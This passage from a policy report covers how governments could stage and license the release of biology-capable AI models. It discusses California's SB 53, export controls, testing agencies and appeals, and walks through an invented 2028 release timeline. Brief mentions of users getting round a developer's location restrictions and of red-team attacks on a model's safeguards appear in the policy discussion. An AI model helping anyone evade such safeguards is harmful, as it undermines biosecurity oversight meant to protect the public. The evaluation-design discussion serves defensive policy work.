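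In the United States, New York and California have laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. SB 53 does not let California block a release, but an employee who thinks a company is widening access too early can warn the state with less fear of losing their job.

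The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws. The law firm Lathrop GPM traces the effort to an executive order of December 2025. Pillsbury noted that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. A federal bill would have suspended conflicting state laws for three years, but Enterprise DNA reported that it had stalled in the House. None of the three newer federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

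| Power | Who can use it | When it applies | What it can do to a biology model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under the June order | NSA director, if the developer takes part | Before trusted partners get the model | Probably nothing, since the known tests are for hacking |
| NIST's testing agreements | NIST's AI testing centre, if the developer takes part | Before release | Shape it, if the developer acts on the results |
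| Export controls | US Commerce Department | Before or after release | Stop it for foreign nationals, and possibly for everyone |
| White House accord | The companies' own boards and auditors | During training and use | Shape it, as far as the company allows |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | When a model with systemic risk enters the EU market | Shape it, or restrict or withdraw the model in the EU |
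| AISI's tests | AISI, if the developer takes part | Usually before release | Shape it by finding weaknesses |
| China's 2023 rules | Cyberspace Administration of China | Before a public service opens | Slow or stop it, mainly over content |
| California's SB 53 | State authorities | At release and after incidents | Shape it through disclosure and fines |

### What the Fable episode means for biology

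The June directive showed that a government can stop a hosted model almost at once. The government could not have done so if Anthropic had published the weights.

It also showed that nationality is a poor test of danger. An American citizen could misuse a biology model, and many of the biologists in American laboratories are foreign nationals. The scientists in Anthropic's September report had already got round the company's location restrictions, so they would probably have evaded a nationality rule too, while honest foreign users would have obeyed it.

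One of GPT-Rosalind's first biodefence users, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is based in Norway and was using the model against an Ebola strain that, as Buntz noted, had no licensed vaccine. If Lutnick had sent OpenAI the same directive in June, the coalition would probably have lost access to the model in the middle of the outbreak.

A blunt order can still be worth giving. In the earlier invented example, a fully open model saved 10,000 lives a year. Switching off both the public and restricted versions for 19 days would lead to about 520 more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the shutdown would be justified if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 1 in 19,000. Officials with a credible warning could reasonably believe that it did. But each further month would lead to about 830 more deaths, so they would also need to know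 what evidence would let them end the shutdown.

Such evidence would be harder to get in biology. Anthropic could run the reported jailbreak against its new classifier and measure how often the block worked. It could do the same with a biology jailbreak, but officials would still not know how much the answers would help someone in a laboratory. The Active Site trial took about eight months from its first session to publication. After a biology scare, a government without agreed tests might keep a useful model offline for months, or restore it without knowing whether the danger had been real.

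Trusted access lets governments issue narrower orders. OpenAI knows which organisations use GPT-Rosalind, so it could suspend access for one country, one institution or one type of work. On a public tier, a developer that can block all biology requests within hours can offer officials that option instead of a complete shutdown. Developers should build and test these controls before launch, because if an order comes three days later, they won't have time to start sorting customers.

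The government kept its informal influence after the shutdown ended because it became Anthropic's partner in enrolling life scientists. There is no published rule for how officials decide which laboratories are acceptable, or for how an excluded laboratory could ask them to reconsider.

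## How a state could run a staged release

According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, and the department has kept the right to reimpose the restriction. A legislature could replace such improvised decisions with a procedure that developers and scientists know in advance. The legislature would have to settle which models need review, who tests them, who decides, what evidence is required for each stage, how long a stage may last, who vets users, and how people can appeal.

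### What triggers a review

Reviewing every biology model would overwhelm any agency, since Epoch AI counted 1,196 released in about two years. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, an article in *Science*, proposed mandatory tests before release for only two kinds of biological model:

- models trained with very large amounts of computing, for example more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, on very large amounts of biological sequence or structure data
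- models trained with less computing on especially sensitive data that few people have, such as new measurements of what helps a virus spread

A federal agency would arrange the tests and could impose safety measures, such as limiting a model to hosted access, but openness would be the default. The rules would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

Computing power is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to danger in biology. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while some tools in Epoch AI's catalogue took about a day to train on a single processor. A state would therefore rely mainly on the data trigger to cover specialist tools. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) notes that the European Union presumes a general-purpose model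 poses systemic risk at a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> level.

A model like Fable 5 might not meet either of the 2024 criteria, because it learned much of its biology from ordinary text. Bloomfield and colleagues partly anticipated this and wanted regulators to be able to widen the definition, for instance to include models that run laboratory experiments on their own.

Measured ability is closer to what matters, but it can't be known until the model is tested. The state could therefore combine the triggers. Large general models, and any model trained on sensitive data, would take a standard test lasting a few days, and only those scoring above a threshold would go on to a full review. Cai and colleagues suggest that success rates on their ABLE test could inform such thresholds, and that systems with high scores could be limited to managed access. But no standard thresholds exist yet, as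 Chan and colleagues point out, so the agency would have to set provisional ones and revise them.

The agency should also decide beforehand how it will respond to each score. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026), a RAND report, proposes an "if-then" framework that links particular abilities of biological tools to particular policy responses. Setting the responses in advance makes it harder for a company with a launch date to explain away a worrying score.

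### Who tests and who decides

NIST's testing centre already examines models for biological risk, but NIST has no power to penalise anyone who ignores the results. A separate regulator could make the release decisions. This would also spare the testers from having to defend their own test whenever a developer challenged a refusal.

The regulator should not be the body that funds the research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has often written the safety rules for work it pays for and left university committees to apply them. In their 2026 paper on pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues argue for a neutral arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. NIH now has another conflict of interest because it is assembling data to train biology models.

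Officials are more likely to be blamed for an attack than for a drug that arrives a year late. To balance this, the panel that decides on each stage could include a member responsible for stating how delay would harm patients.

Some tests are dangerous because finding out whether a model can design a pathogen might mean making one. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest harmless substitutes. A tester could have an AI-controlled robot try to build a benign pathogen, and set a threshold for the share of steps it completes without human help.

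### What opens the next stage, and when

The agency needs to know what the model can do without its refusals, how well the safeguards work in the version the next group will get, and what happened during the previous stage. It should publish the required results before the stage begins. It should also check whether DNA suppliers have updated their screening software.

Each stage needs a deadline and a legal rule for what happens if the agency misses it. Treating a missed deadline as refusal would let an understaffed agency block a model indefinitely without giving a reason, while treating it as approval would let a developer get a model through by submitting more paperwork than the agency can review in time. The default could depend on how reversible the step is. If the deadline passes, a hosted model could move automatically from one vetted group to a larger one. For a public launch, the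 developer could ask an appeal tribunal to decide instead. A missed deadline should not allow anyone to publish the weights of a high-scoring model.

Ordinary American rulemaking is too slow for a staged release, because rivals might have a comparable model before the process ends. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of AI licensing, describes up to 90 days of White House review for a major rule, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review. Those steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. If the agency wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies, it may need separate approval, which can take about another seven months.

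Congress could avoid most of this delay by writing the stages, deadlines and appeal rights into the law and letting the agency update its tests by public notice. The agency would still have to explain its thresholds, because courts can strike down criteria that look arbitrary.

### Who vets users, and who hears appeals

Developers can admit users day to day, since they already run the accounts. But a scientist who wants to use three companies' models should not have to prove to each one that her laboratory exists. The state could check each institution once, consulting security records that companies cannot see, and issue a credential that has an expiry date and that every developer accepts. Each developer would still decide which functions to switch on and monitor how the customer used them.

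A state should avoid the problems with NIH's privacy rules for human genetic data, under which committees of agency staff decide which scientists may see the data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months to decide, that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary or obscure, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. They point out that the Environmental Protection Agency already offers appeals to independent tribunals.

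A developer and a scientist who is refused access need different kinds of appeal. The developer disputes a test result or a threshold, so its case should go to a tribunal with technical advisers and then, if necessary, to a court. The scientist usually disputes a judgement about her own laboratory. A small panel could settle that within two weeks using documents and a phone call.

A good licensing scheme would have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and would require the government to justify each refusal. In the US, a scheme would legally need these features if the constitutional protection of free speech covers model weights. Mark and Scher think it probably doesn't, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

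### Four designs

**Voluntary testing** can start immediately and needs no new law. When it works well, companies show government testers things they would hide from a regulator, because the testers cannot punish them. Britain's AISI found weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards this way. But the developer that most needs checking can decline to take part, or take part and launch whatever the testers find.

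**Testing as a condition of government purchase** would give companies a financial reason to cooperate. SecureBio wants independent biological tests for any model the US government buys or deploys, and legal protection for developers that submit their models and fix the problems testers find. The government could change its purchasing rules fairly quickly, but the legal protection would probably need an act of Congress. That protection might attract even companies that sell nothing to the government, because any developer could face lawsuits after an attack.

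The main weakness of using government contracts and legal protection as incentives is that they won't influence every developer. A university that gives away a protein design tool has no government sale to lose and may not worry much about lawsuits. Legal protection could also reward a company for passing an easy test. The protection should cover only the kinds of harm that the testers examined, and should end if the company concealed a result or failed to act on one.

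Under a system of **independent verification bodies**, private organisations would test the models. The nonprofit Fathom has spent two years developing the idea and describes it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government sets the safety outcomes, licensed expert organisations compete to check whether models meet them, and companies volunteer for the checks in return for a trusted label and clearer legal standing. At their best, these bodies could hire specialists whom a government cannot afford and update their methods faster than an agency. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares them to the firms that audit companies' accounts.

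That comparison also shows that if developers choose and pay their own checkers, a strict checker loses business to a lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning a checker to each model and paying for the work from a levy on developers. Even an honest checker would have trouble finding good tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend.

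A Virginia bill, summarised in VPAP's *SB384* (2026), would have let these bodies apply for licences from the state's information technology agency. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) instead requires a feasibility study by 1 November 2026. The legislature set aside $25,000 for it. The standards under study concern personal injury and property damage in general, so biology would be a small part of them.

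Choosing who grants the licenses is also a problem. *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reported in October that the state had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks. A state delegate nevertheless expects Virginia to regulate AI in 2027, according to *Delegate* (Kutner, 2026).

**Licensing** would require developers to get permission before a release. It is the only one of the four designs that can stop a developer who disagrees with the test results, and it lets the agency attach conditions to each stage. Its main weakness is that a mistake by one agency affects everyone. An agency with slow procedures or outdated thresholds could hold back a useful model for a year, and no competitor could offer patients an alternative. In the United States, licensing would also need a new law, because Mark and Scher find that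 no existing agency has clear authority to restrict AI models in general.

The 2024 *Science* proposal is close to a narrow form of licensing, and keeping the scope narrow is the best protection against the design's main weakness. A state could license only the few models that score above the threshold, have independent bodies run the routine tests, and run the most sensitive tests itself. It could rely on purchasing rules while the legislature debates the other measures.

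### What to borrow from older rules

Phased drug trials are the closest precedent for widening access. A company tests a drug on a small group first, states in advance what result would count as success, and watches for problems after approval. Independent monitors can stop a trial early. All of these features would suit a staged release.

A trial without incidents is weaker evidence of safety for a biology model than for a drug. A drug's side effects appear in the patients who take it, but the worst harm from a biology model would be very rare and would fall on people who never used it. If 50 institutions use a model for three months and none misuses it, the true rate of misuse among such institutions could still be as high as about 6%. If none of 5,000 scientists misuses it, the rate could still be as high as 0.06%, or three in every 5,000. Even these figures assume that somebody would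 notice the misuse, and an attacker could wait until the trial ended. The agency should therefore use the early stages mainly to learn whether alerts, vetting and account suspensions work.

The registration of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens is more useful for vetting. In the United States, a laboratory must register before possessing any pathogen or toxin on an official list. The government checks the background of each person who will have access, inspectors visit the laboratory, and the registration expires after at most three years. A state could copy these checks on institutions and individuals, and give registered laboratories quick access to restricted models.

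But registration covers people who hold dangerous pathogens, and many people who design proteins on a computer hold none. A list of known pathogens is also of little use for judging new designs. The hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that GovAI worries about are the least likely to be registered.

Reviewers of dual-use research ask whether an experiment could produce something dangerous, weigh that risk against the benefit, and agree on precautions. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) adapts this process to AI in three phases: identifying the risk, comparing it with the benefit, and reviewing the decision as the work changes. The last phase matters most for models because new tools can change what an existing model can do.

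This kind of review has worked unevenly. US rules depend on whether a scientist can "reasonably" anticipate creating a more infectious pathogen, and Bloomfield and colleagues consider such standards too vague for local committees to apply consistently. The rules also apply mainly to institutions that receive government money. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* recommends extending them to private companies and to research done entirely on computers. That would close two gaps, but a committee that reviews one experiment at a time would still struggle with a model that thousands of people use for different purposes.

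### An invented release, step by step

Suppose a company tunes a general language model for biology, and in December 2027 the model scores above the threshold on the short test. The law then requires a full review. The dates and numbers in this example are invented.

| Planned dates in 2028 | Who has the model | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January to 24 February | Government testers, working on the company's computers | The model cannot carry out a whole dangerous project by itself, and the company can suspend any account within an hour |
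| 1 March to 30 May | 50 institutions | At least 40 use the model regularly, the company has resolved every serious alert, and DNA suppliers have updated their screening against the model's designs |
| 5 June to 3 September | 5,000 verified scientists | Testers with false identities get in no more than once in 50 attempts, and the public version's safeguards survive four weeks of attack by outside experts |
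| From 5 September | Everyone, with safeguards | The agency reviews the release after six months, or sooner if a test result changes |

The safety test requires 40 institutions to use the model regularly because the agency would learn almost nothing from three quiet months if most of them barely used it.

The testers also have an agent attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous design project, using the model and ordinary design software. If at any stage the agent succeeds in more than 20% of attempts, only the 50 institutions may use the model's functions for running such software. In February it succeeds in 4% of attempts.

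In late June a university publishes a much better design tool. The testers repeat the exercise with it, and on 20 July they report a success rate of 31%. The company has not changed its model, and none of the scientists has done anything wrong. The agency withdraws the software functions from the 5,000 scientists the same day, but lets them keep the rest of the model. It also pauses the timetable for the public release.

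The company appeals on 24 July, arguing that the university's tool caused the problem. The tribunal rejects the appeal on 7 August, because the published threshold covers the model together with any available software, and a second laboratory has repeated the result. By then the company has built a block that stops the agent from running design tools on dangerous targets. On 31 August the success rate is down to 5%, and the testers have found no way round the block. The scientists get the functions back on 5 September and complete the remaining 45 days of their stage. The public version opens on 23 October.

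Meanwhile, a virologist in Nairobi has been refused access for lack of publications. She appeals on 12 June. The panel calls her institution's biosafety officer, who confirms the project, and she has access by 26 June.

The setback delays the public release by nearly seven weeks, and the whole process takes about nine and a half months. Anthropic estimates that rivals would need 6 to 12 months to catch up, so the process would finish before they did only if they took longer than about nine and a half months. If a comparable model without safeguards appeared in May, the agency would have to decide whether the remaining stages still protected anyone.

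### Objections to a state scheme

The agency cannot publish its test questions, so outsiders might suspect that it favours some companies or invents reasons for refusals. It can publish almost everything else, including thresholds, deadlines, scores in broad bands and the reasons for each decision. A second laboratory with security clearance can repeat any test that leads to a refusal. GovAI recommends that developers report uplift in a standard format, which would also let outsiders see whether the agency treats similar models alike.

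**Staged release would favour large firms.** A million-dollar safety review is a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training, but it could exceed a university project's whole budget. Large companies can also send staff to help write the standards. The narrow trigger would spare most small developers, and the state could pay for tests of models from universities and small firms and reserve some of the first 50 places for small institutions. These measures would reduce the advantage but not remove it, because a large company can afford to wait nine months for revenue, while a start-up may not survive the delay.

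Government testers would get the most capable version of a model, without refusals, before anyone else, and officials might be tempted to use it for spying or weapons research. Other governments would have little reason to accept assurances, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but, as Chan and colleagues note, has no system for verifying compliance.

The law could limit the risk by giving the testing to a civilian agency, keeping the weights on the developer's computers, and banning any use except testing. An inspector who reports to the legislature could hold the access records. Testers from an allied country could also take part, which would make secret misuse harder. A determined government could still evade these limits or build its own model. Of the objections to a domestic scheme, this is the hardest to answer, and it is a good reason not to let an intelligence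 agency run the biology tests.

**Delayed medical benefits.** In the earlier invented example, opening a model to everyone saved 10,000 lives a year, and trusted access preserved 90% of that benefit. Suppose access for the 50 institutions alone would preserve half. The timetable would then result in about 3,100 more deaths than an open launch on 10 January. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than about 1 in 3,200.

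Government testing takes less than a fifth of the time but accounts for about 45% of the lost lives, because nobody outside the government can use the model during those weeks. The state should therefore shorten that stage first. Testers could start on an unfinished version during training and use the final weeks only to check what has changed.

**Foreign and open models.** A national scheme can cover every hosted service sold in the country, wherever the developer is based, but it cannot stop people from downloading weights published abroad. In 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications on biological models. They found that 58% had an author in the United States, and that Americans had worked on 18 of the 20 models that used the most computing. American rules could therefore reach much of the field, but those figures are more than two years old, and many tools that need little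 computing come from elsewhere.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that verification, thresholds and access control all depend on rules, so a government that abandons them loses its means of seeing and containing the danger. The paper makes this argument against the view that a country which regulates alone only handicaps itself, but it accepts that no country can manage the risk alone. Both points seem right, and even a few months' head start is useful if the state spends it building defences.

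The scheme should set stricter conditions for publishing weights than for hosted access, because a developer cannot move a model back to an earlier stage once its weights are public. Testers should also train a model further before deciding whether its weights are safe to publish. Within weeks of the publication of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, other scientists had trained it further on data from a harmless family of human viruses.

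The law should also require a new review within 30 days whenever someone publishes an equally capable model without safeguards. The agency could then lift restrictions that no longer protect anybody, or keep them if the new model is weaker than its publisher claimed.

Agreement between countries would do more than any of these provisions. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* reports that in April 2026, scientists at the International Dialogue on AI Safety in London called on states to treat AI-enabled biological misuse as a common threat and to set up tiered oversight. Governments could begin by accepting each other's test results. A developer would then face one set of tests instead of a separate set in each country, and would have less reason to launch first in the country with the weakest rules.
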